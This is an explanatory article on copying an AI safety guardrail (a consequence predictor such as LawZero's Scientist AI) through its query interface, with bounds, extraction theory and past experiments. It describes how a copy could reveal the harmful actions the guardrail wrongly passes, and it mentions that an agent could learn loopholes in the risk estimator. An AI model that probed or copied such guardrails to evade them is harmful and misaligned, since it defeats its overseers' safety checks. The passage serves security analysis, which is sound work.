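# Copying an AI consequence predictor to get around limits on its use

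## What is a consequence predictor, and why would someone want a copy of it?

A consequence predictor is an AI system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to a stated outcome, usually some kind of harm. Its designers mostly intend it as a guardrail that stops an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for instance by running commands or placing orders) from taking actions that look too dangerous. Good forecasts of harm are also useful to someone who wants to cause it, so an operator may limit who can question the predictor and how often. A user could try to get around these limits by using the permitted questions to train a local imitation (the copy) of the operator's system (the original), and then questioning the copy without limit.

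The most fully described design is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Nobody can copy it yet because it is unfinished. LawZero's *Research* describes it as work in progress that should one day provide guardrails for agents, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* says the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing commercial models. Simpler predictive guardrails already exist as research systems, including *SafePred* (2026), *SeerGuard* (2026) and *DreamGuard* (2026), although *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more on predictions does not reliably improve safety.

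### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose an AI agent that runs a warehouse's stock system proposes lowering the reorder point for packing tape from 40 boxes to 10, so that the system orders new tape only once 10 boxes remain. Before the change takes effect, the agent's software sends it to a consequence predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each question to the predictor has two parts, a context X and a statement Y. Here X is the current stock, the usual delivery times and the proposed change, and Y is "the warehouse runs out of tape within a month". The predictor returns the probability of Y given X, and the guardrail compares it with a threshold set by the operator to reach a verdict, which is to pass or block the change. If the threshold is 5%, the guardrail would pass the change at a probability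 of 3% and block it at 8%.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate piece of software around the predictor, called the scaffold, which receives a goal from outside, develops a plan and proposes the actions, while the predictor itself proposes nothing.

Real safety rules are vaguer than "runs out of tape within a month". If the operator's rule is "do not disrupt shipping", it is unclear whether a parcel that leaves a day late counts as a disruption, or only one that never leaves. In Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, one component generates the plausible readings of the rule, and another estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them. An action therefore has to look safe under every plausible reading. They would also tighten the threshold when the estimate is uncertain, so that an estimate of 3% that could easily be 7% does not pass a 5% limit.

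*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the design, which instead applies the threshold to the risk the action adds compared with holding back. This excess risk is measured as a difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the tape would run out with probability 1% anyway, and with probability 3% after the change, the excess is ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 1.1. The system blocks when the excess is above a set limit, so a shortage that was coming in any case does not count against the change. When the guardrail applies to an answer, a block means that the user receives a "noprediction" symbol instead of the probability.

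The predictor in the 2025 design keeps no memory between questions and gives identical answers to identical questions. It therefore behaves as a fixed function from questions to numbers, and a would-be copier can train a second network on examples of its questions and answers. Because it keeps no memory, the predictor also has no record of a user who has sent ten thousand nearly identical questions, so the software around it has to keep that record. The copier doesn't strictly need to question the predictor directly. Someone who runs an agent behind the guardrail and watches which changes go through collects one verdict per proposal.

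### The cautious estimate

The 3% depends on a theory of how the warehouse works, and several theories may fit the sales records equally well. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all agree with the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their forecasts amounts to a vote, which goes wrong when the member with the right theory is in the minority. Going by the most pessimistic member is safe, but then any far-fetched theory can block every action.

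The authors' solution weighs pessimism against plausibility. Write D for the data so far, x for the context and the proposed action, H = 1 for the event that harm occurs, and τ for a theory, with τ* the true one. For each theory, multiply its posterior probability (how plausible it is given the data) by the probability of harm that it implies. The theory with the highest product is the cautious theory, τ̃. The result is a bound:

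$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde{\tau}, D)$$

The real probability of harm is at most the probability under the cautious theory, and the guardrail rejects the action if this upper bound exceeds the threshold.

Some invented numbers for the warehouse show the effect. Suppose there are three theories of the demand for tape:

| Theory | Plausibility | Risk of running out | Product |
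|---|---|---|---|
| Demand stays steady | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| A seasonal peak is coming | 8% | 20% | 0.016 |
| A large new customer is coming | 2% | 60% | 0.012 |

The average risk, the sum of the products, is 3.7%, so a guardrail that used it would pass the change at a 5% threshold. The cautious theory is the seasonal peak, so the bound is 20% and the change fails.

The inequality is guaranteed only if the true theory is among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero, and the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. Even then, the guarantee starts only after "enough" data, with no general figure for how much that is. Another version, also proved, covers data that shift over time. It takes the highest risk over a set of plausible theories and holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

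They tried both versions in a toy game. An agent picks among ten actions with random rewards, and a reward above a certain limit counts as harm and ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, when the guardrail for shifting data had a broad set of plausible theories, it rejected almost every action, which kept the agent alive but earned it very little reward. With a narrow set, it rejected few actions, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of harm was one half. The numbers don't carry over to real predictors, because the game is tiny and its calculations are exact in a way that no real predictor's could be. But a real guardrail's verdicts would probably also differ from the facts in a direction that depends on its settings, and someone who trained on them would pick up those errors along with the knowledge.

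In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for running such a check on every action because tests before deployment are spot checks, and an attacker may come up with cases that the testers did not. One problem he lists as unsolved is whether the agent that proposes the actions could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A person with a copy of the estimator could look for the same loopholes deliberately and take as long as they liked.

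### Misuse, and limits on questions

The Scientist AI's designers, Bengio and colleagues, anticipated part of this in the 2025 paper. They write that a user could exploit the system's theories and inferences for harm, such as designing weapons or tailoring propaganda to sway elections. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. Their remedy is a second guardrail, made from another instance of the same system, which judges the questions and answers themselves. If it estimates that the probability of harm from a question or its answer is above a threshold, it withholds the answer. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and they add that technical measures will not suffice without laws and treaties.

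Bengio and colleagues' formal safety case of 2026 does not cover deliberate misuse by people, such as copying a predictor to get around limits on its use. It also excludes adversarial questions, though it discusses defences against them as future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the point about misuse for a general audience. The safety case's theorem concerns the danger that training might produce a predictor that misleads its users in a coordinated way, but even a perfectly honest predictor can help someone who intends to misuse it.

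The second guardrail checks one question at a time, which gives the operator little help in spotting someone who is building a copy. In the warehouse, it should stop the question "which change would empty the shelves before anyone notices?" But it has no reason to stop "how likely is a shortage if the reorder point for tape drops to 10?", and the training data for a copy can consist of thousands of questions like that one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, raised a related worry that question-answering AIs, or oracles, may give answers that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. They were thinking of AIs that collude to manipulate people, but answers used to train a copy can add up in a similar way.

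An operator therefore has reason to look beyond refusals. The main options are these:

- Quotas cap the number of questions per user or per period; the nearest commercial practice is charging per query, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe as typical of cloud machine-learning services.
- Refusals withhold answers that look dangerous, as both versions of the Scientist AI design provide.
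- Vetted access ties answers to a user's verified credentials, an idea that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) puts forward for general AI models; OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that AI companies already run vetted programmes.
- Coarse answers give "pass" or "block" in place of a probability; Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a short list of permitted answers for oracles, at the extreme yes or no, to prevent manipulation rather than copying.
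- Logging keeps a record of questions so that the operator can look for suspicious patterns, and Zhao and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the defences open to commercial services.

Of these five restrictions, the published plans for a consequence predictor include only refusals as a defence against misuse. Coarse answers come from work on a closely related system, where they serve a different purpose, and an operator would borrow the other three from ordinary AI services. Together, the restrictions determine the query budget, which is the number of questions that one user, or a group of users acting together, can put to the original. Whether a restriction appears in published plans is a separate question from how much it slows down someone copying the predictor.

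### What counts as a copy

In computer security, training a copy of a model from its answers is called extraction, or model stealing. The attacker chooses questions, sends them to the original model, records the answers, and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy may also match the original on questions the attacker never sent.

"The same answers" can mean several things, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted them out for classifiers, models that put each input into one of several classes. They begin by ruling out a literal duplicate. Many different sets of internal weights compute exactly the same function (double everything that flows into a suitable neuron, halve everything that flows out, and the output does not change), so no amount of questioning can reveal which set the original has. Three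 weaker standards remain, here from the hardest to the easiest:

- Functional equivalence requires that the copy give the original's answer on every possible input.
- Fidelity is the probability that copy and original agree on an input drawn from some chosen distribution; the authors count agreement on the class, which for a guardrail is the verdict.
- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy's answer is the correct one, on inputs drawn from the real task.

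Fidelity measures how well a copy matches the original's answers, as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes it, while accuracy measures how well the copy matches the truth. If the original wrongly approves a change that will empty the shelves, a faithful copy will approve it too, but an accurate copy will block it. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict whenever the original is imperfect.

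They conflict only slightly on an ordinary scorecard, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose there are 10,000 proposed changes to the stock system, of which 100 are harmful, meaning the real chance of a shortage is above the operator's threshold. The original passes all 9,900 harmless changes and blocks 96 of the harmful ones. It wrongly passes the other four, so its miss rate (the share of harmful actions that it passes) is 4%. Copy A blocks all 100 harmful changes and passes everything else. Copy B passes the same four harmful changes as the original, but it also blocks 100 harmless changes that the original passes.

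| | Accuracy | Fidelity | Original's four misses that it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.96% | – | – |
| Copy A | 100% | 99.96% | 0 |
| Copy B | 98.96% | 99.00% | 4 |

Copy A scores better than copy B on both headline measures and is even more accurate than the original. But someone who wants to know what the original will wrongly let through can learn all of this from copy B and none of it from copy A.

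A fidelity figure means little unless one knows which inputs it covers. Jagielski and colleagues leave the input distribution open in their definition of fidelity, and they note that an attacker who wants to craft deceptive inputs would care about altered inputs rather than everyday ones, and perhaps most about the mistakes. For a consequence predictor, the inputs that matter to such an attacker are harmful actions with estimates near the threshold, which may be rare in a sample of everyday proposals.

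### Two reasons to want one

An attacker might copy a consequence predictor to plan with its forecasts or to find harmful actions that the original would let through. These two uses require different kinds of copies.

Someone who wants a copy for planning needs it to predict the world accurately. Suppose a contractor wants the best possible reorder points for a hundred warehouses but can ask the original only fifty questions a day. The contractor wants to know whether the tape will run out, not what the original would have answered. Copying the original's mistakes would make the plans worse, and so would copying its deliberate caution, such as reporting 20% where the best estimate is 3.7%. This resembles what Jagielski and colleagues call theft, where the attacker wants the value of a model without the expense of building it. The contractor could instead train a predictor on sales records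 and never question the original, so the original's answers are worth collecting only if they contain knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. The answers of a very capable predictor might contain such knowledge.

A tape supplier might want the warehouse to order far too much tape and have some way of suggesting changes to the agent. The supplier needs a change that fills the storeroom but still passes the guardrail. It already knows what would fill the storeroom, but it needs to predict the original's verdict, mistakes included, so its copy needs fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance, because the attacker studies a copy it can inspect to prepare an attack on an original whose inner workings are hidden.

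Finding harmful actions that the original predictor misses requires an independent idea of which actions are harmful. A faithful copy can't be used to find them by itself, because it also rates them as safe. Its use is to predict the original's verdict on an action already thought to be harmful. An attacker who knows exactly what damage they want to do already has that independent idea. An attacker who hoped to learn from the predictor which actions are harmful would need an accurate forecaster as well as a faithful copy, and the same set of answers may not be enough to produce both.

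The restrictions also affect the two projects differently. If the operator gives out only "pass" and "block", the contractor loses most of what it needs for planning, since a pass does not distinguish a risk of 4% from one of 0.1%. The supplier loses much less because it wants to copy the verdict, although the probabilities would have made training easier by showing how close each change came to the threshold.

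Improving the original predictor also makes a copy more useful to the planner and less useful to the supplier, who has fewer misses to find. If every estimate were exact, there would be no misses, and a copy's fidelity to the original would be the same as its accuracy. Anything that still went wrong after an action passed would be bad luck, at odds the operator chose to accept. No one expects a real predictor to reach that limit. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues name the errors of a learned estimator as an open problem for this kind of guardrail, and the supplier would be looking for those errors.

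## How many queries does a copy need in theory?

A lower limit follows from counting. Information comes in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a copier needs K bits, beyond what they already know, to pin down the original exactly, and each answer carries at most b bits. After n queries they have at most n × b bits, so an exact copy requires

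$$n \;\ge\; \frac{K}{b}$$

If K is 1 billion bits, the model is about the size of 62 million parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training) stored at 16 bits each. A probability rounded to a whole per cent has 101 possible values, from 0% to 100%, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. An exact copy then needs at least 150 million queries, which would take the contractor with fifty questions a day more than 8,000 years.

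A bare verdict carries less. It is worth a full bit only if "pass" and "block" are equally likely. If the original blocks 1% of randomly chosen proposals, a verdict carries on average at most

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 \;-\; 0.99\log_2 0.99 \;\approx\; 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

because the answer is nearly always the "pass" that the copier expected. The minimum rises to about 12 billion queries.

| Answer | Most it can carry | Fewest queries for K = 1 billion |
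|---|---|---|
| Whole per cent, all values equally likely | 6.66 bits | 150 million |
| Verdict, half of the queries blocked | 1 bit | 1 billion |
| Verdict, 1% of the queries blocked | 0.081 bits | 12 billion |

A copier can get from the last row towards the middle one by choosing proposals close to the threshold, where it can't guess the verdict and each answer yields nearly a full bit. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to attack classifiers of tabular data. The attack takes two inputs that the original puts in different classes and searches between them for the point where the answer changes. The paper also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that linear models can be reconstructed exactly if each answer comes with its gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to each input feature. A gradient contains one number per feature, so b is far larger than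 for a single probability.

K is harder to estimate than b. It can be smaller than the model's file, because the copier needs only one of the many sets of weights that give the same answers. K also depends on what the copier starts with. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a model's owner may have adapted it from a public one, in which case a copier who starts from the same public model has to learn only the changes.

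The bound also applies only to exact copies. An approximate copy can omit bits that rarely affect an answer, and the copier may get some of the remaining bits from other data, such as sales records. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that query counts in the extraction literature are low mostly because the attackers started with such data.

Counting gives a minimum, and there may be no method that comes near it. For some models there is a very simple one.

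### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the plainest ways to predict a probability. The model multiplies each of d features of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds, so each answer gives the copier one linear equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 equations settle them. Suppose a small predictor estimates the risk of running out of tape from two features, the reorder point and the delivery time. Three questions are enough, even if they describe a rather odd warehouse:

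| Reorder point | Delivery time | Answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 boxes | 0 days | 26.9% | −1.0 |
| 10 boxes | 0 days | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| 0 boxes | 2 days | 50.0% | 0.0 |

The first row gives the constant, −1. Ten boxes lower the log-odds by 1, so each box lowers them by 0.1. Two days raise the log-odds by 1, so each day raises them by 0.5. The copier can work out any other case without another query. With deliveries every four days, for instance, the risk is 4.7% at a reorder point of 40 boxes and 50% at 10 boxes.

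Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient here, provided that no query's equation follows from the others. The copier can write all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number doesn't depend on how much data the owner trained on. A predictor with two features takes three queries whether it learned from a month of sales or fifty years, so a copier can skip nearly all the work of learning from data.

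The method also works for some more complex models. When a model chooses among several classes, no formula can solve the equations, but a computer can search for weights that fit the model's answers. Tramèr and colleagues needed about one query per unknown weight for the multiclass version of logistic regression. For a small neural network with one hidden layer (a row of units between input and output), the search can settle on weights that fit imperfectly. They used five queries per unknown weight to reach 99.96% agreement with the original model on test data.

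All of this depends on precise probabilities. Rounding blurs the equations, and a bare verdict gives only an inequality.

### Random questions and chosen ones

Suppose the original passes every reorder point above some level between 0 and 1,000 boxes and blocks everything below it. A copier who sees only verdicts can ask about 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer. Each question halves the range, so ten questions find the level to within a box. Someone who only sees verdicts on random proposals has to wait until two of them fall close to the level, one on either side, which takes on the order of a thousand proposals.

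Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, use the same one-dimensional case to introduce active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks which examples get labelled. They observe that extraction is active learning in which the operator supplies the labels unwillingly. The version that fits best is query synthesis, in which the learner can make up any input. Any algorithm that learns a family of models by query synthesis is therefore also an attack on that family, with the same number of queries and the same chance of success.

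The best-studied family is the linear separator, which adds up weighted features as logistic regression does but reports only on which side of a threshold the total falls. Write ε for the share of inputs on which copy and original disagree, so that fidelity is 1 − ε. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, learning from random examples takes on the order of d/ε queries, and learning from chosen ones can take as few as d log(1/ε). For 1,000 features:

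| Disagreement ε | Random examples, d/ε | Chosen queries, d log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 6,600 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 13,300 |

Each further digit of fidelity requires ten times as many random examples as the one before, but only the same few thousand queries if the copier chooses them. By the counting bound, writing down 1,000 weights to a precision of ε takes roughly 1,000 × log₂(1/ε) bits, so chosen queries yield about one bit each, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. Random queries become less informative as the copy improves. Once the copy agrees with the original on 99% of inputs, about 99 out of 100 random queries return the verdict it already predicts.

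The logarithmic figure requires the original to be a linear separator. It also requires suitable inputs, since the guarantees that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite hold for particular input distributions, such as log-concave ones, which include the bell curve and the uniform distribution over a ball.

Much of the advantage disappears when the copier's family of models can't quite reproduce the original. Say the original treats December differently in a way that no weighted sum of the features can express. Then even the best weighted sum disagrees with it on some share of inputs, ν. Chandrasekaran and colleagues restate known bounds for a learner that wants to come within ε of an error ν that it can't remove. (In their setting ν is the original's own error against the truth; for someone who copies verdicts, the leftover disagreement takes its place.) On the least favourable distributions,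 the numbers of queries are at least of the order of

$$\text{random: } \frac{\nu+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\,d \qquad\qquad \text{chosen: } \frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,d$$

With 1,000 features and ν = 5%, coming within one percentage point of the best possible copy takes about 600,000 random examples or 25,000 chosen queries. Coming within a tenth of a point takes 51 million random examples or 2.5 million chosen queries. Choosing the queries still reduces the number needed by a factor of about twenty, but ten times the precision now takes a hundred times as many chosen queries, whereas in the earlier case it required only a few thousand more. So a copier can expect quick progress until the disagreement falls to about ν, and slow progress after that.

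Random errors in the answers do less damage than one might expect. If the operator reverses each verdict with some probability ρ below one half, and draws afresh each time, the copier can repeat every question and go with the majority. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this multiplies the number of queries by at most

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

where q is the number needed without noise and δ is the chance of failure that the copier accepts. If the operator reverses 10% of verdicts, an attack that took 10,000 queries takes up to about 170 times as many for δ = 1%. But repetition works only if the errors change from one time to the next. The Scientist AI design of 2025 gives identical answers to identical questions, so asking again would be a waste of budget, and any fixed errors that the copier can't model would simply add to ν.

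The number of queries also depends on the kind of rule the original follows. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), a paper on checking models for bias by querying them, mentions two quantities that govern how many queries active learning needs, the disagreement coefficient and the star number. Both measure, roughly, how freely models in a family can differ on a single input while agreeing on the rest. If the original could have an exception at any input, no query can rule out many possible exceptions at once, so the copier has to check the inputs one by one.

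### Models that are provably hard to copy

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, for any number k, some two-layer neural networks only 3k units wide take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy exactly, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. This holds even if every answer includes the network's raw output scores. Each of these networks can return zero everywhere except in a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space, and in the worst case the copier has to try every place where that region might be.

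With 256 possible values per feature and k = 10, the network has a width of 30 and the number of queries is about 10²⁴. In the warehouse, this would be a predictor that outputs zero risk unless ten settings have one particular combination of values. Specifying that combination takes only 80 bits, so the counting bound would allow a copy after 80 yes-or-no answers. Copying takes far more queries than that because no available query splits the possibilities in half, and nearly every answer is the zero that the copier expected.

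But a copy of this network that always answers zero agrees with it in all but one case in 10²⁴. The theorem rules out guaranteeing functional equivalence with few queries, but a copy made with few queries can still have high fidelity. How much the theorem should reassure the operator depends on what the exception does. If the exception is the one harmful change that the guardrail wrongly passes, such a copy lacks the case the supplier needs.

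Even a copier who had an exact copy might be unable to confirm it. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for such problems, meaning one whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most doubt that one exists. This result too concerns the worst case. The proof uses a pair of networks that differ only at the solutions of a number puzzle. A copier who wants a useful imitation can test it on a sample instead.

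A third result applies to fidelity as well as to exact copies. Jagielski and colleagues draw on work by Das and colleagues on deep networks with random weights and yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The number of examples needed to learn such a network grows exponentially with its depth, for any method that uses the data only through noisy averages. These methods, called statistical-query methods, include gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. So the obvious attack, collecting answers and training on them, fails on these networks once they are deep enough.

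However, the theorem covers only networks with random weights, which is a severe restriction. Nobody deploys such networks, and training may well produce functions that are easier to learn. Natural inputs also tend to occupy a small, orderly part of the input space, which makes fidelity much easier to achieve than functional equivalence, as Jagielski and colleagues note. The theorem also doesn't apply to a copier who examines individual answers closely instead of averaging over them.

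### Networks that give up their weights

The most successful attacks of that kind exploit the ReLU, a common type of unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. If one plots its output over two input features, the surface consists of flat facets that meet at creases, and at each crease one unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues use the creases to recover a network with one hidden layer:

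1. They vary the input along a straight line, where the output forms a chain of straight segments. When a stretch contains a single crease, they measure the slope at both ends, extend the two lines and compute where they cross. This takes a handful of queries, however precisely they want the location.
2. At the crease, they nudge each input feature in turn and measure how much the slope changes from one side to the other. The change equals the weight from that feature into the unit, multiplied by the weight out of it. The ratios between these products give the incoming weights up to a common scale, and the scale makes no difference to the output.
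3. They work out on which side of the crease the unit is active, using a few further queries that change the input to that unit alone.
4. With the first layer known, the rest is a linear problem like the one for logistic regression.

The attack needs fewer hidden units than input features, weight vectors that don't depend on one another, and raw outputs with 64-bit precision.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the idea to deeper networks. They treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher, recover the first layer, "peel off" that layer and start again on the next. From a network with about 100,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, they obtained a copy whose output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. It took about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. They list what the attack assumes:

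- The attacker knows the architecture, that is, the number of layers and the size of each.
- The attacker can feed in any real numbers as inputs.
- The answers are the network's complete outputs, not just the most likely class.
- The network computes with 64-bit precision.
- The output is a single number, which they adopt for convenience.
- All the units are ReLUs.

They considered only the last of these fundamental and expected that others could relax many of the rest.

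Later work has partly borne them out. The 2020 attack needed few queries but could take exponential computing time. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, Canales-Martínez and colleagues dealt with that problem. Chen and colleagues then asked whether an attacker who sees only the winning class, which for a guardrail is the verdict, can make a functionally equivalent copy. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, reports that this is possible in polynomial time for ReLU networks. If that holds generally, withholding the probability makes an exact copy harder to produce but not impossible.

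*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that the polynomial bound doesn't hold generally. The problem is units that are almost always switched on, because they rarely produce a crease for the attacker to measure. A single such unit can stop the attack, and leaving it out of the copy causes a non-negligible error. Finding an input that switches the unit off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The number of layers therefore matters here too, as it did for gradient descent on random networks, but for a different reason.

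These results are consistent with the worst case of 10²⁴ queries, because a search for creases fails on a network whose output is flat almost everywhere. Jagielski and colleagues say that any claim that an attack is efficient must rely on assumptions that exclude such networks.

Papers from 2026 have challenged the remaining assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cuts the computing time of a slow step in the verdict-only attack by several orders of magnitude, in tests on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. These networks are tiny by current standards. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) both address the case where the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Asselineau and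 colleagues presented an attack on networks with "non-linear activations" at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, so the reliance on ReLUs may also be temporary.

Ajarra and Basu report that Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that any low-rank language model can be learned in polynomial time with conditional queries. A conditional query, roughly, supplies the beginning of a text and asks how it continues. A model has low rank if a limited number of quantities capture everything the beginning contributes to the continuation. The result covers a whole class of text models and does not depend on ReLUs or creases. However, "polynomial" only describes how the time and number of queries grow, and both can still be enormous for a model of realistic size.

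### What fails when the predictor reads free text

A predictor like the Scientist AI takes its context and its statement as text, so a copier can't feed in arbitrary real numbers. The crease attacks rely on changing an input by a tiny amount and observing how the output changes, but there is no sentence a millionth of the way from "lower the reorder point" to "cancel the order". A copier can change a number within a sentence, from 10 boxes to 11, but a language model breaks text into fragments and turns each into a fixed list of numbers, so a small change in the quantity needn't be a small change in what the network receives. Text also limits binary search, which works for the reorder point, where the values lie in order, but has no obvious counterpart for two differently worded plans.

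Tramèr and colleagues discuss a mild version of this problem, in which the service converts raw inputs into features before passing them to the model, so the copier controls the features only indirectly. For the linear models they tried, retraining on well-chosen inputs worked about as well as it did with direct control, but Lowd and Meek's exact line-search method, an earlier attack on linear classifiers, no longer applied. They expected that copiers could also reverse-engineer simple text features such as word counts, but they didn't test this, and modern language models process text in much more complicated ways.

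Answers in whole per cents are also far less precise than 64-bit numbers, and slopes computed from rounded numbers over short distances are useless. Verdict-only attacks don't need the probability, but they need inputs extremely close to the decision boundary, which text doesn't allow.

ReLUs are no longer a safe assumption either. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all state-of-the-art models used ReLUs or close relatives, but today's language models usually have smoother units. Their attention layers, which let each part of a text influence the others, also multiply computed quantities together. The models' outputs therefore curve where a ReLU network's would be flat, and they have no clean creases to find.

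Some of the theorems' assumptions may hold for the predictor. Its output is a single number, as Carlini and colleagues assume. A copier may know the architecture if the operator started from a public model. The 2025 design also behaves as a fixed function, which every theorem here requires, but an operator who retrains the predictor every month would break that assumption, even unintentionally.

The low query counts in active learning depend on the family of models, and nobody has reason to think that a predictor's verdicts on text follow a linear separator in features that the copier knows. Any practical copy would be another language model with some leftover disagreement ν, so after the early gains, the bounds imply that further accuracy takes many more queries. Liu and Moitra's theorem fits the input best because it is about text, but it requires the predictor to be low-rank, or close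 to it, and the copier to be able to ask for continuations. A consequence predictor gives the probability of one statement at a time, or only a verdict.

The hardness theorems don't apply to real predictors any better, so an operator can't take much comfort from this. A real predictor has trained weights rather than random ones, and nobody built it to hide a single exception among 10²⁴ inputs. The counting bound does apply, since it depends only on K and on how much information each answer can carry. But it limits exact copies, which neither the contractor nor the supplier needs. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues judge current theory insufficient to quantify the fundamental limits of extraction under different constraints. None of these theorems gives a number of queries for an approximate copy of a predictor that reads free text, so any estimate has to start from experiments.

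## How many queries have extraction experiments used?

Published experiments have used from ten queries to thirty million. The best-known ones copied classifiers that sort tabular data or small images into a few fixed categories, so their query counts can't be applied directly to a predictor that reads descriptions of actions. But the experiments do show what raises or lowers the count, and roughly by how much.

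### From hundreds of queries to millions

In 2016, companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML automatically trained models on data that customers uploaded, and charged for queries to those models. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then copied them through the ordinary customer interface. They used 650 queries to copy an Amazon logistic regression model that recognizes handwritten digits, and 1,485 to copy one that predicts people's income. Some of the 1,485 queries were used to find out how Amazon sorted numbers into ranges before passing them to the model. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the copies cost about 7 and 15 cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

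BigML sold access to decision trees, which have no weights to solve for. A decision tree runs each input through a series of tests, such as whether the reorder point is below 20, until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that holds the answer. BigML returned a class and a confidence score, and this pair often differed from leaf to leaf, which helped tell the leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature at a time and noted when the pair changed, to work out which tests led to which leaf. Extracting a tree with 26 leaves, trained on credit records, took 1,150 queries.

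Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked with less information, using only the most likely class. They had an online service called MetaMind train a network on 50,000 handwritten digits, and they did not know what kind of network it was. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, then doubled the collection six times, to 6,400 images labelled by the original network. The resulting copy recognised 67.00% of the digits in a standard test set, compared with 94.97% for the original. The copy was still accurate enough for their purpose, which was to find slightly altered images that the original would misclassify. The original misclassified 78.72% of the images they prepared using the copy.

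Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) targeted larger image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*. They found that random images from a different source than the original's training data were enough to train a copy that performed well. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested how well a model can be copied without starting with any images. They trained a generator network to invent images on which the copy and the original disagreed, while training the copy to match the original. For each query, the original returned a probability for every class. Copying a model that reads digits in the SVHN collection took 2 million queries. Copying a model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, took 20 million, and the copy was still clearly worse than the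 original. Another 10 million queries raised the copy's accuracy only from 88.1% to 89.9%.

Extraction experiments have used the fewest queries against services that explain their answers. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit such explanations. In one, Milli and colleagues copied a small network that classifies handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with ten queries, each returning a gradient. They needed 1,000 queries when the network returned only class labels.

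| Experiment | Original | Answers | Queries | Cost | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression for digits, on Amazon | Probabilities | 650 | $0.07 | 100% agreement on tested inputs |
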